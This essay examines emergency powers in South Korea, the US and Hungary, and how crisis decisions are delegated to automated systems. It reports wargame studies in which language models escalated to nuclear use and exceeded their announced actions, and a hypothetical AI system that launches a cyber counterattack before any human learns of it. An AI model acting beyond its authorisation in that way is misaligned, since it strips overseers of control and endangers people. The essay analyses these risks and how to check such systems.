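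Yoon was also appealing a 30-year sentence for sending drones into North Korea. Prosecutors accused him of trying to raise tensions to justify martial law. His lawyers said the flights were a response to thousands of balloons carrying rubbish from the North. If the conviction stands, it will show a weakness in any list of grounds for an emergency, because a president who commands the armed forces may be able to create the danger the constitution requires.

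South Korea's success also depended on things that no rule could guarantee. The opposition held a majority in the Assembly, its members could reach the building, and the soldiers were reluctant to use force. A president whose party controlled the legislature might have kept martial law for much longer, even under the same constitution.

### American emergencies that rarely end

In the United States, the president can usually keep an emergency going even when most of Congress wants to end it. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976, after finding that several emergencies, one dating from 1933, had never ended. Under the Act, a president who declares an emergency must name the statutes whose powers he intends to use. The emergency expires after a year unless he renews it, and Congress is supposed to consider every six months whether to end it.

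Under the National Emergencies Act, the two houses of Congress could originally end an emergency by majority vote without the president's consent. In 1983 the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress could not use votes of this kind to override the executive. Since Congress amended the Act in 1985, the president has been able to veto a resolution ending an emergency. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so if all 100 senators vote, 34 can keep an emergency in force, whereas 21 could end one under the last step of Ackerman's escalator.

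In 2019, President Trump declared an emergency at the Mexican border after Congress had refused him the money he wanted for a border wall. Both houses voted to end the emergency, but he vetoed their resolution and they could not override the veto.

More than 40 US national emergencies were in force in late 2025, the oldest declared by President Carter in 1979 during the Iran hostage crisis. Temple University describes presidential renewal as routine. This is less alarming than it sounds, because most of these emergencies support economic sanctions against foreign governments, companies or individuals, and Congress has generally been content to leave them in place. But if Congress accepts the sanctions, it has reason to authorize them through an ordinary law. Using emergency declarations for long-term policy accustoms officials and courts to renewals made without much thought, and it leaves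 the powers available for less familiar purposes.

In 2025 Trump used emergency powers to impose tariffs. That October the Senate voted to end the emergencies behind several of them. The National Emergencies Act sets a deadline for voting on such resolutions, which Congress included to prevent its leaders from avoiding a vote. But the Republican majority in the House of Representatives had adopted rules under which days of the session did not count as calendar days toward that deadline. This delayed the deadline for months, until the rules lapsed at the end of January 2026. In February the House voted to end the emergency behind the tariffs on Canada.

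Courts were more effective, though slow. A trade court ruled against the tariffs in May 2025 and an appeals court largely agreed in August, but the tariffs remained in force until the Supreme Court ruled against them in *Learning Resources* in 2026. The Court did not decide whether drug trafficking or trade deficits were real emergencies, so its ruling limited what a president can do after declaring an emergency but did not make it harder to declare one.

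Trump responded by announcing a temporary tariff under a section of the Trade Act of 1974 that allows tariffs of up to 15 percent for up to 150 days, unless Congress extends them. The section requires no declaration of emergency, but it restrains the president more than the National Emergencies Act does, because the tariff ends if Congress does nothing, whereas a president can continue an emergency if Congress does nothing.

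### An emergency that outlived the pandemic

Mamulashvili, a human rights fellow at Harvard, argues that temporary measures almost never disappear once an emergency fades. She thinks the pandemic set a precedent for collecting large amounts of personal data in the name of public health. Her general claim is too strong, since governments ended nearly all of their pandemic curfews, school closures and travel bans. She is more convincing about data systems, which an agency can easily keep and use for other purposes once it has paid for them.

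Some emergency measures are also worth keeping. In 2020 the British Parliament gave cafés and restaurants in England a quick way to get permission for tables on the pavement, and in 2023 it made the scheme permanent, although customers no longer had a medical reason to sit outside. Normalisation is a problem when people lose rights or oversight they would not have given up in ordinary times, and they lost neither when this scheme became permanent.

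In March 2020 Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary declared a "state of danger" over COVID-19, which allowed it to suspend statutes by decree. It ended this emergency in June but declared another that November and a third in February 2021, which parliament extended into 2022. In May 2022, days before the third was due to expire, parliament amended the constitution to allow a state of danger over a war in a neighbouring country as well. The government immediately declared one over the war in Ukraine, and parliament was still extending it in 2025.

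Each emergency had a legal basis, and the war in a neighbouring country was real. But government by decree, which ministers had introduced to fight a virus, continued almost without a break after they stopped citing the virus. A time limit on each declaration could not prevent this, because the government could replace one emergency with another. Ackerman's rule on new declarations addresses this problem by requiring as many votes for a new emergency as for the old one.

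Ackerman's escalator might still have failed in Hungary. After the election of April 2022, Orbán's party and its ally held 135 of parliament's 199 seats, or about 68 percent. They could have passed the 60 percent vote alone but would have needed a few opposition votes to reach 70 percent. However, they had the two-thirds majority needed to amend the constitution, so they could have abolished the escalator before it stopped them. A country that adopted Ackerman's plan would have to make repealing the escalator at least as hard as winning the last vote it requires.

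## How crisis decisions are handed to automated systems

Ackerman's escalator and Canada's Emergencies Act are both designed for emergencies that last long enough for people to meet and vote. A cyberattack can be over before the president hears about it. Even in a flood, the officials who order an evacuation may depend on a forecast they could not have made or checked themselves. Computers are fast and can process far more data than any staff of officials, so governments have reasons to let automated systems do part of the work. The effect on emergency government depends on which part of the decision they hand over.

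### Four degrees of delegation

Suppose the Canadian government uses a computer system to monitor a rising river. The government could give the system any of four roles, each of which leaves people less to decide during the flood.

| Degree of delegation | What the system does in the flood | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Forecasts that the river will reach six metres by midnight | Whether this is an emergency and what to do about it |
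| Recommending | Proposes evacuating three districts | Whether to approve the proposal |
| Acting under delegation in advance | Sends out the evacuation order when a gauge reads six metres | The trigger and the response, both chosen before the flood |
| Judging the emergency | Works out from many kinds of data whether the danger is grave enough, then sends out the order | Whether to grant this authority at all, and whether to withdraw it |

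Informing and recommending are both decision support, because a person formally takes the decision. But an official who has two minutes to consider a recommendation and no way to check it may approve whatever appears on the screen. *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026), the introduction to a special issue on AI and the decision to go to war, discusses this danger as automation bias, the tendency to trust and follow what a computer produces. An official with a strong automation bias can still refuse a recommendation but hardly ever does.

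It can also be hard to separate acting on delegated power from judging whether there is an emergency. A gauge can show that a river has reached six metres, but whether an attack is "imminent" is a matter of interpretation that no instrument can measure. If software makes that interpretation, it determines whether there is an emergency as well as responding to it. Constitutions that allow an emergency for "general danger" also require interpretation, but an official has to make it and can be asked to explain it.

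Rossiter wanted one person to declare an emergency and another to hold the emergency powers, because leaders gain from emergencies. That motive doesn't apply to software, but letting one system both declare an emergency and use the powers still removes the person who might have noticed a false alarm.

### Present uses

In disaster management, AI has proved most useful for supplying information. SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a review by European science academies for the European Commission, found that AI can be effective at monitoring the environment, giving early warning, assessing damage from satellite images and processing social media posts. These are standardised tasks with plenty of data, typical of frequent disasters such as floods, wildfires and droughts. Forecasters can also check a weather prediction against the weather that follows,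 whereas an estimate of a neighbourhood's vulnerability is much harder to check.

SAPEA considered AI poorly suited to new situations, situations without suitable training data, and decisions that involve moral choices. A flood-forecasting system that works well in one river basin may fail in another where the river behaves differently or there are fewer sensors. These limits matter because emergency powers exist largely for events that nobody foresaw, and a model trained on past disasters is likely to perform worst in those events. In the Canadian flood, the government could reasonably rely on software to forecast the water level while leaving people to decide whether to force residents from their homes.

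Erskine and Miller distinguish AI that supports decisions about war from automated self-defence, in which a state effectively lets a machine start an armed conflict in particular circumstances. They cite reports that a security consultancy and contractors working with American special forces have tested systems for predicting an adversary's attacks. Intelligence agencies also use AI to collect and analyse information that reaches leaders indirectly. These uses of AI inform decisions. The company Scale AI promotes Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 model, for planning military operations, which comes closer to recommending decisions.

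Erskine and Miller concede that it is still speculative to say AI will influence decisions to go to war more directly, though they call this "imminent and inevitable". They cite the spread of AI into other kinds of decision, rivalry between states, and the commercial interests of technology companies. These are good reasons to expect pressure on governments, but governments can resist it, as they have so far with nuclear weapons.

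Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, note that all the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine, have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use these weapons. Such pledges rule out letting a machine launch a nuclear weapon on its own, but they allow it to inform and recommend. Erskine and Miller therefore doubt that having a human "in the loop" is enough. A president may have to rely on AI-generated assessments that she cannot understand or audit. Several of the 18 US intelligence organisations might also bring her conflicting assessments from different systems. Vold, a contributor to the special issue, is more hopeful and suggests that AI could help tired or emotional commanders reason better by narrowing their options.

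In cyber defence, computers already act without human approval. Rozenshtein (2025) reports in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that the American federal cybersecurity agency's systems block more than a billion suspicious connection requests a year. Nobody could approve these blocks one at a time, and an official can usually reverse a mistaken one before it does much harm. Delegating decisions in advance is easiest to defend when both conditions hold. An automatic attack on another country would be harder to defend, even if decisions had to be made too quickly or in too great a number for people to approve each one.

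### Delegating the start of hostilities

The American law professor Ashley Deeks argues that by letting a machine use force in self-defence, a state may in effect have delegated the decision to start a war (UVA Law, *Using Artificial Intelligence in Warfare Creates Constitutional Concerns, Argues Professor*). States may come to think they need such machines for "hyperwar", combat too fast for people to direct. For example, a government might let its cyber systems respond to an attack on a military base by activating software it had already hidden in the attacker's networks, causing physical damage.

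Deeks reaches this conclusion by comparing machines with military officers. President Eisenhower gave seven military officials the authority to launch nuclear weapons, and more recent presidents have let the armed forces carry out offensive cyber operations without presidential approval. One reason to delegate nuclear authority in advance is that an attack that killed the president or cut him off from his commanders might otherwise prevent any retaliation. But Deeks thinks such delegations can weaken civilian command over the use of force and make it hard to identify who made a decision. The person with the delegated power may also do something the president did not intend.

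If letting a machine start hostilities is also a delegation, a government has to ask the same legal questions about it: whether the constitution allows the president to delegate this decision, and whether Congress may limit the delegation or at least require the president to report it. Reporting is important because national security delegations are often classified, and Congress cannot object to one it does not know about. Deeks asks each state to examine its own law and urges Congress to legislate for strong oversight, but she does not claim that every delegation to a machine would be unlawful.

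Eisenhower's delegation is a weaker precedent for delegating to machines than it may look, because an officer who received a false warning of attack could look for other evidence or wait. In South Korea in December 2024, soldiers' hesitation helped defeat Yoon's declaration of martial law. A machine would wait only if its designers had built it to, and whether it could ever exercise discretion is a separate question.

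The best argument for automatic retaliation is that it may deter an enemy who hopes to strike before anyone can respond. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them. But a government that cannot call off retaliation cannot stop it when it is launched by mistake. Erskine and Miller describe one of Deeks's scenarios, in which autonomous underwater vehicles escalate an encounter into war partly because one of them cannot recognise a warning shot as a signal.

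### A counterattack before breakfast

In a lecture in October 2025, Rozenshtein, another American law professor, described a hypothetical attack on an electricity grid. The example illustrates how several degrees of delegation can combine within a few minutes.

| Time | What happens | Degree of delegation |
|---|---|---|
| 3:47 a.m. | A foreign military's AI probes the control systems of the grid on the American east coast | None on the American side |
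| 30 milliseconds later | US Cyber Command's AI detects the probe and puts the probability that it is reconnaissance for a future attack at 99.7 percent | Informing |
| Less than a second later | The system rejects monitoring, counter-probing and blocking as inadequate | Judging the emergency |
| Immediately afterwards | It selects a counterattack on the foreign military's command systems | Acting under delegation in advance; this would be recommending if a person had to approve |
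| Immediately afterwards | It finds authorisation in existing protocols and releases malicious software | Acting under delegation in advance |
| About three minutes after the probe | The software has disabled air defences, disrupted communications and destabilised the attacker's own power grids | The result of that action |
| 3:51 a.m. | A Cyber Command officer learns of the completed operation | Informing, too late to affect the decision |
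| 7:30 a.m. | The president hears about it over breakfast | Informing, too late to affect the decision |

The leaders of Congress find out later that day, when CNN reports it.

The most important step between the detection and the counterattack is when the system classifies the probe as a danger that only force can meet. A probability of 99.7 percent does not determine the response, and an officer who saw it might have decided to watch the intruder for a while. The system applied rules that somebody must have written or trained, without anyone considering whether they suited this case.

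The retaliation is hard to justify even if the assessment is correct. The probe was reconnaissance, so no attack on the grid had begun, and the danger was not imminent in Walzer's sense. The system rejected blocking because it would be only temporary, but even that would have given the officer time to wake the president. The need for speed is a much stronger reason to let a computer detect and block an intrusion than to let it attack another country's air defences. If the foreign system had shut down the grid in the first second, a counterattack three minutes later could at most have prevented a further attack.

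Even if the 99.7 percent figure is accurate, a system that makes ten such assessments a day would get about 11 of 3,650 wrong each year, and each error could start an unprovoked attack. The figure also concerns only the purpose of the probe, not whether the counterattack is proportionate or how the other country's automated systems will respond.

A government could delegate less than this by letting the system block intrusions automatically, requiring it to alert an officer at once, and reserving any attack abroad for the president. The French law of 1878 on the state of siege similarly let the president act first but left parliament to decide whether to continue. As part of a wider argument about presidential power, Rozenshtein worries about a larger delegation, in which a president's own AI systems assess threats and determine what counts as an emergency.

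### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can't test such systems in real wars, so they have put language models (programs trained on large amounts of text, such as those behind ChatGPT) in charge of imaginary countries. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which eight countries, all run by the same model, interacted for 14 simulated days. Each country could choose among 27 actions, from trade negotiations to a nuclear strike. All five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Those models are now obsolete, but later researchers have built on the design.

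In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the experiment to see whether users could reduce escalation. Lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, cut the average escalation score by up to 48 percent. Asking the model to write de-escalation strategies before it acted cut the score by 57 percent and eliminated nuclear strikes. They concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

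That conclusion is too strong for an experiment with one small model and ten runs for each change. Even with the de-escalation instruction, the countries escalated somewhat over the 14 days. And if fewer than 50 extra words can make a model much more cautious, other words could presumably make it more aggressive, so whoever writes the instructions has considerable influence over the advice.

Payne ran a more demanding test with three newer models, which played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. Both sides chose at the same time. The options ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war, and a rule simulating accidents sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one. The table gives the percentage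 of each model's games in which it reached each of three levels of escalation.

| Model | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | Full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war twice (last column) but never chose it. In one of those games, it chose a nuclear campaign that it described as strictly limited to military targets, and the accident rule turned this into an all-out attack. Only Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war, in one game.

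In 329 turns of play, the models never chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up. When one side took a nuclear action, including a threat, the other de-escalated only about a quarter of the time.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline, but in only 17 percent of the games without one. Payne admits that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories, because only some of the crisis scenarios had deadlines. The result is still worrying for emergency government, where a shortage of time is the main reason for using an automated system. A model that seems restrained in tests without deadlines may not be restrained in an emergency.

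Payne's rates of nuclear use are probably weak evidence of how often these models would recommend nuclear weapons to a real government. His game gave territory to the side that took the more aggressive action, and a side with a large enough lead won. The instructions also described one of the leaders as unpredictable. The models' choices may have reflected these incentives and assigned roles. The study also had no human players for comparison.

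Jensen and colleagues, from a Washington research institute and Scale AI, found far less nuclear use when they asked models single questions with no game to win. They gave eight models 151 crisis and arms-control scenarios in many versions and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, each model chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of its answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and no model chose to use the weapons in 2 percent or more of its answers.

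The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and for 24 percent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A president who asked once would not know that asking again might have produced the opposite advice. But consistency would not make the advice safe, since Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most consistent model on these questions, also chose to use nuclear weapons most often.

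The models' answers varied with the country they were advising. On average, they chose a nuclear option in 31 percent of answers for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. This may partly reflect real differences in policy, since some states openly threaten early nuclear use. Jensen and colleagues also report that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese rather than English. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) examines this difference, which is harder to justify than the one between countries.

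The benchmark is limited by its multiple-choice questions, which leave out much of what an adviser might suggest, such as consulting allies or asking for more information. Scale AI also has a commercial interest in military uses of language models. Without human answers to the same questions, we can't tell whether the models are more aggressive or less consistent than the officials they might assist. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) addresses this gap by measuring how closely models agree with people in exercises designed for human training, including one about a wildfire.

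These experiments show that a language model's advice can depend on a deadline, a few words of instruction or chance, though they do not show that such models always escalate. This is a strong reason against letting a language model judge whether an emergency exists, but it does not apply to a simple program that closes a floodgate when the water reaches a marked level.

### Whether systems stay within their authority

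Delegation in advance also requires a system to stay within its authority. Having a language model state its plans before it acts may not reliably show a government whether it will. In Payne's games, Claude Sonnet 4 did what it had announced 84 percent of the time at low levels of escalation, but at higher levels it went further than it had announced in 60 to 70 percent of its moves.

The rules of the game allowed this, so Claude did not exceed its authority, and the result does not show that it would disobey a real order. Developers can also build much narrower systems for emergency work. But a government that delegates a crisis response to a general-purpose model should not assume the model will stay within its stated plans.

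When Lucius Manlius, the Roman dictator appointed to hammer in a nail, went beyond his task, the tribunes could make him resign. In Rozenshtein's scenario, no officer hears of the automated system's counterattack until it is complete. A limit on such a system would therefore have to work without anyone intervening, for instance by denying it access to the software needed for an attack.

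## Whether a machine can exercise emergency discretion

Denying a system access to certain tools limits the harm it can do, but doesn't settle whether it should make decisions that call for judgement at all. In Locke's *Second Treatise of Government*, executives need prerogative because rules made in advance sometimes fail. A program that closes a floodgate when the water reaches a mark only applies a rule, so it may fail in the cases that prerogative is meant for. A system that has learned from examples to judge danger may respond sensibly to a case that no rule covers. But in Locke's account, people let their rulers depart from the law because they trusted them, and nobody has placed that kind of trust in a machine.

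### Setting a trigger is a decision about emergencies

A fixed trigger has advantages over an official. It works at any hour, and it treats rich and poor districts alike if the river reaches the same height in both. It is not influenced by a desire to stay in office or win an election. Its designers can also make its power to issue orders expire after 72 hours unless parliament renews it, and it will not use force to stop parliament from meeting.

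Somebody still has to choose what triggers an automatic emergency order. When a minister approves an evacuation order that is issued automatically if a river reaches six metres, the government has in effect declared a conditional emergency in advance.

This seems to count against Schmitt's claim that no rule can specify beforehand when normal conditions have ended, since a rule can do so fairly well for a river. Schmitt could answer that people still made the decision, only earlier. He could add that someone must be able to override the program when a gauge breaks, or when a dam fails before the water has risen downstream, and he might call that person the sovereign. But a law can specify who may override the program, for how long, and who reviews the override. The trigger moves most of the decision to a time when parliament can debate it.

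A system that starts and ends emergencies automatically could do more than most constitutions to satisfy Rossiter's rule that the people who hold emergency powers should not decide when an emergency begins or ends. However, the executive usually buys the system, sets the trigger level and can change it later. A minister who lowers a flood trigger from six metres to four will cause more emergencies without announcing any. Rossiter's rule should therefore cover the settings as well. If parliament must approve a declaration, it should also have to approve any change to the trigger level, and a minister who gains power from a high reading should not control the gauge.

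### Circuit breakers on the stock market

Since 1988, American stock exchanges have used a market-wide circuit breaker, a rule that stops trading in all shares when prices fall past a fixed threshold in a day. The exchanges introduced it after the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell by 22.6 percent on 19 October 1987.

Today's rule compares the S&P 500, a broader index of 500 large companies, with its value at the previous day's close. A fall of 7 percent stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13 percent stops it for another 15. A fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day. Each of the 15-minute halts can happen only once a day, and neither can happen at or after 3:25 p.m.

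The 7 percent trigger stopped trading four times in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. According to the MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), the halts began at 9:34:13 a.m. on 9 March, 9:35:44 a.m. on 12 March, 9:30:01 a.m. on 16 March and 12:56:17 p.m. on 18 March. The 16 March halt came one second after the market opened, before most of the companies in the index had completed their opening auctions. Nobody had to decide whether a pandemic justified a halt. The Chicago exchange that trades futures on the index halted trading manually each time, after a telephone call, and took about a minute longer, and about 4,400 contracts traded in those gaps.

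The group concluded that the mechanism "worked as intended" and calmed the market without causing harm. Its members came from the exchanges that run the mechanism and from firms that trade on them, so they were partly judging their own work. On all four days, prices fell further after trading resumed. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports more mixed results. Just after reopening, prices became more volatile and the gap between buying and selling prices widened, but trading volume rose and buyers returned to the stocks that had fallen most. On balance, the study suggests that the halts helped to stabilise the market. This is reasonable evidence, though it comes from ten days of a single crisis.

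The exchanges needed several attempts to find this trigger.

| Year | Fall needed for the first halt | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 points on the Dow, then about 12% | No halt before the exchanges changed the trigger |
| January 1997 | 350 points, then about 5.4% | A fall of 4.54% stopped trading that October |
| 1998 | 10% of the Dow | In May 2010 the Dow fell about 9% and recovered within minutes, with no halt |
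| 2012 | 7% of the S&P 500 | Four halts in March 2020 |

By October 1997 the market had risen, so a 350-point fall was a smaller percentage loss, and a milder emergency, than it had been in January. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, found that the Dow had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945, and they wanted a much higher threshold. People therefore still need to review a fixed trigger between crises. The exchanges adopted the 2012 version only as a pilot, and the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2021) records a proposal to make it permanent.

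A known trigger may also help cause the emergency it is meant to contain. In 2016 some advisers to the SEC pointed to evidence from China that traders rushed to sell as prices neared the limit, for fear of being unable to sell once trading stopped. They proposed going back to 10 percent. The MWCB Working Group found no sign of this "magnet effect" in March 2020, but it had no data on what happens as prices approach the 20 percent limit, where the fear of being locked in should be greatest.

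Automation is acceptable here largely because the rule is about the size of a market fall, which the program can measure directly. It does not have to work out what a 7 percent fall means or whether a virus or a rumour caused it. Its response is also mild. It halts trading for 15 minutes, and the halt ends without anyone's consent. The program cannot repeat the same halt that day, so it cannot keep prolonging the emergency. If the exchanges have chosen the wrong level, they can correct it before the next crash.

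### When most alarms are false

Missile warning is harder because the system must infer an attack from signals that other things can also produce. In a hypothetical example, suppose that one event in 10,000 is an attack, and that a detector catches every attack but raises a false alarm in 0.3 percent of harmless events.

In 10,000 events, the one attack sets off the alarm, and so do about 30 of the 9,999 harmless events. Of roughly 31 alarms, only one is real. The same result follows from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of an attack once the alarm has sounded:

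(1 × 0.0001) ÷ (1 × 0.0001 + 0.003 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.032, or about 3 percent.

The detector is right about 99.7 percent of harmless events, and an official who hears that figure may easily take it for the chance that an alarm is real. (The 99.7 percent in Rozenshtein's grid scenario was meant to be that chance, which is much harder to establish.)

Attacks are also far too common in the illustration. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reports that in 1979 and 1980 American warning centres held 1,500 to 2,000 conference calls a year about possible missile launches, and judged fewer than 100 a year potentially threatening. If one in 10,000 of all these events were an attack, there would be a nuclear attack every five to seven years. If one in a million were an attack, about one alarm in 3,000 would be real.

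Whether 3 percent is enough depends on what the alarm triggers. With 30 false alarms for every real one, an automatic response is worth having only if it prevents at least 30 times as much harm when an alarm is real as it causes when one is false. Closing a floodgate might easily pass that test, but launching missiles could not, because a launch on a false alarm would start the war the system was built to deter.

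A second detector helps a great deal if its mistakes have different causes from the first one's. If it also has the same error rates as the first, and the government acts only when both sound, about 92 percent of those alarms will be real. But if one fault can set off both detectors, the second adds little.

All these figures assume that harmless events occur by chance. An adversary who knows what triggers the alarm may be able to set it off deliberately, perhaps to provoke an attack on a third country or to raise so many false alarms that officers ignore a real one. Senators Hart and Goldwater, who investigated the American false alarms of 1980, worried that an enemy might feed "stray and erroneous data" into the warning system. Keeping the trigger secret gives some protection, but it also prevents the public from judging a rule that in effect declares an emergency. Stock exchanges can publish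 their triggers because pushing down the prices of 500 large companies by 7 percent would be enormously expensive. They rejected using a single traded product as the trigger partly because a brief imbalance in orders could move its price.

### Stanislav Petrov's judgement

On 26 September 1983 Soviet satellites reported an American missile launch, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a warning centre near Moscow, had to decide whether the attack was real. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) says he had ten minutes. According to BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), the system rated the alert's reliability as "highest", and his instructions were to rely on the computer. He telephoned headquarters and reported a malfunction. A satellite had in fact mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for missile launches.

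Petrov had several reasons for doubt. Briefings had told him that an American attack would be massive, and it made no sense to begin a nuclear war with five missiles. Ground radar showed nothing. He also knew the system unusually well, since he spent most of his time adjusting its software, and it had gone into service before it was ready. He was even bothered by how clear the alert was, because it had passed 28 or 29 separate checks. In the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), he says he was "only 50/50".

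A programmer could have turned some of these reasons into rules. For instance, the system could have ignored attacks by fewer than ten missiles, but an enemy who learned of that rule could have sent nine. Petrov weighed the warning against what he knew about the machine and an attacker's likely aims. He exercised a modest form of the discretion Locke had in mind, though he used it to refrain from acting, unlike Locke's official, who pulls down a house.

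Accounts differ on how much depended on Petrov. He made the right decision, but he was probably not the last barrier to a nuclear war. The BBC describes a protocol of nuclear retaliation, but Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, explains that in peacetime the Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. The leadership first had to send a preliminary command that made a launch possible, and would then have waited for confirmation, normally from nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Even then it could have chosen not to respond. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired general, similarly told the Associated Press that the leadership would have waited for radar confirmation.

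A government can sometimes reduce its need for fast decisions years before a crisis, which matters for the argument from speed. Soviet planners protected missiles in hardened silos. They expected to lose most of their missiles in an attack and to retaliate with the rest, so they did not need an answer within minutes. However, this plan meant that the country would have to suffer the first explosions before it replied.

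The same planners also considered an automatic launch system, often called the Dead Hand. A reserve command post would have launched missiles once it had detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership, conditions much stricter than a satellite warning. Podvig finds that the idea lacked support among the leaders and that the system never operated in this mode. In the UVA Law interview, Deeks gives the example of a state that lets its nuclear command system determine on its own whether an attack is imminent, which would eliminate the wait for confirmation. Since 2020, Russian doctrine has allowed for nuclear use on "receipt of reliable data" about a missile attack, and somebody would have to decide what counts as reliable.

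Missile retaliation lacks nearly everything that makes an automatic trading halt acceptable. Sensor readings need interpretation, and an enemy has reason to fake them. A missile strike can't be undone, whereas a trading halt can end after a set time. The exchanges adjusted their thresholds after a needless halt in 1997 and a crash in 2010 that didn't trigger one, but a government that retaliated by mistake would have no comparable chance to adjust its own.

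Petrov's case is weaker evidence for human judgement than it appears. He told the BBC that his colleagues, trained as professional soldiers to obey orders, would have raised the alarm. The American false alarms of June 1980 support him. On 3 June a faulty 47-cent computer chip inserted the digit 2 into messages about the number of missiles. A display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers, showed two incoming missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. Within minutes, bomber crews had orders to start their engines. NORAD, the command that received data from every sensor, soon reported that none had detected a launch. About twenty minutes later, officers still raised the alert level, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific.

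The fault returned three days later. Officers knew by then that the system was producing false messages, but Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their aircraft again. It stayed on alert for 13 minutes after the other centres had ended their conference. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* observes that the operators' checklists had no option such as "I don't trust this thing". The operators had data showing that no attack was under way, but they gave great weight to a display of random numbers. A person who must follow a checklist adds little to an automated trigger. Human control is worth much more if the officer has separate evidence, understands how the system fails and has permission to disbelieve it.

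### Systems that learn to judge

An automated system might do what Petrov did. It could compare the number of missiles, the radar readings and the satellite's history of faults in less than a second. Its developers could test it on thousands of simulated alarms, far more than any officer will face, and it would work equally well on every shift. Its decisions would not be influenced by fear of a reprimand or a wish to enrich relatives.

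Erskine and Miller object that language models only imitate deliberation and judgement, by predicting which symbol is likely to come next without seeking the truth. They mainly fear that leaders will mistake the output for reasoned or even ethical judgement and hand over decisions they should make themselves. The warning is sound, but the argument about how the models work is not decisive. If a system recognised false alarms more reliably than officers did, a government would have good reason to consult it however it worked, much as the people in Locke's account judged princes by whether their actions tended to the public good.

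But that test requires a record of conduct, which is hardest to obtain for emergencies nobody foresaw, because developers can simulate only those they have thought of. We can rely on a police chief to know that a child's life matters more than property, even in an emergency she has never faced, such as a dam burst. We have much weaker grounds to expect the same of a learned system just because it performed well on familiar floods. Better models may narrow this gap, but a government would struggle to prove beforehand that they had closed it.

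A system without personal ambition is not necessarily impartial either, and the people who control it will still have ambitions. If its developers penalise it more for missing an attack than for raising a false alarm, it will tend to declare emergencies early and end them late.

A legislature could authorise a learned system by statute, after a public debate and a long trial. That would supply some of the consent that Locke's trust involves, but each new version of the software would inherit authority that its predecessor had won by a good record, as the successors of Locke's good princes did. This would also happen much more often than a royal succession. The statute could at least require that authority to lapse with every major update until the new version had passed its own trial.

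Lawmakers could also give a learned system more freedom to reject or question an alarm than to act on one. It might be allowed to cancel an automatic response or refer a suspicious warning to an officer, but not to order an attack. This would use its judgement where mistakes are easier to correct, provided the government can safely wait.

Waiting for human approval can be dangerous. If a dam fails at night and an AI system does nothing until a minister wakes up, people downstream may drown. The system could reasonably sound sirens and send warnings at once, since a false alarm would only wake people up. Forcing people from their homes is a more serious step. A police chief who does this without legal authority knows that she may lose her job, which gives her a reason to be sure that it is necessary. An AI system has no job to lose, so if fear of punishment is to restrain its use, someone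 else has to bear that risk.

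## Who answers for an automated emergency decision

The theories that permit emergency wrongdoing all assume that someone can answer for it. In Walzer's theory, the leader bears guilt; in Gross's, the official risks punishment; in Dyzenhaus's, the official must give legal reasons; and in Locke's, the people may resist the ruler.

Suppose armed groups are seizing towns, and an interior ministry has software trained to identify insurgents from phone and travel records. The law lets the police detain someone only on reasonable suspicion. One night the software lists 400 people, and the police detain them before dawn. One of them is a nurse whose shifts at three hospitals took her along the same roads as the insurgents. The software might have sent the list straight to the police, or the minister might have had ten minutes to approve it.

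### What each theory loses

If the software sends out the list itself, nobody has decided to wrong the nurse, so no leader bears the guilt that Walzer requires. The minister who authorised the system months earlier never weighed the nurse's liberty against the safety of the towns, and may sincerely regard the detention as an accident. A minister who approved the list made a choice, but can tell herself that the software left her no alternative. Erskine and Miller warn that leaders who imagine an AI system can bear responsibility may let themselves "off the moral hook".

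Gross's model works only if officials know they are breaking the law. If software lists people on grounds that fall short of reasonable suspicion and nobody notices, the police could break the law 400 times in a night without any official having decided to do so.

A score of 93 out of 100 is not a legal reason that the nurse can contest, because she cannot tell which of her journeys counted against her. If a judge can examine only the score, the review is what Dyzenhaus calls a grey hole. The minister's approval does not help if the minister had no reasons of her own.

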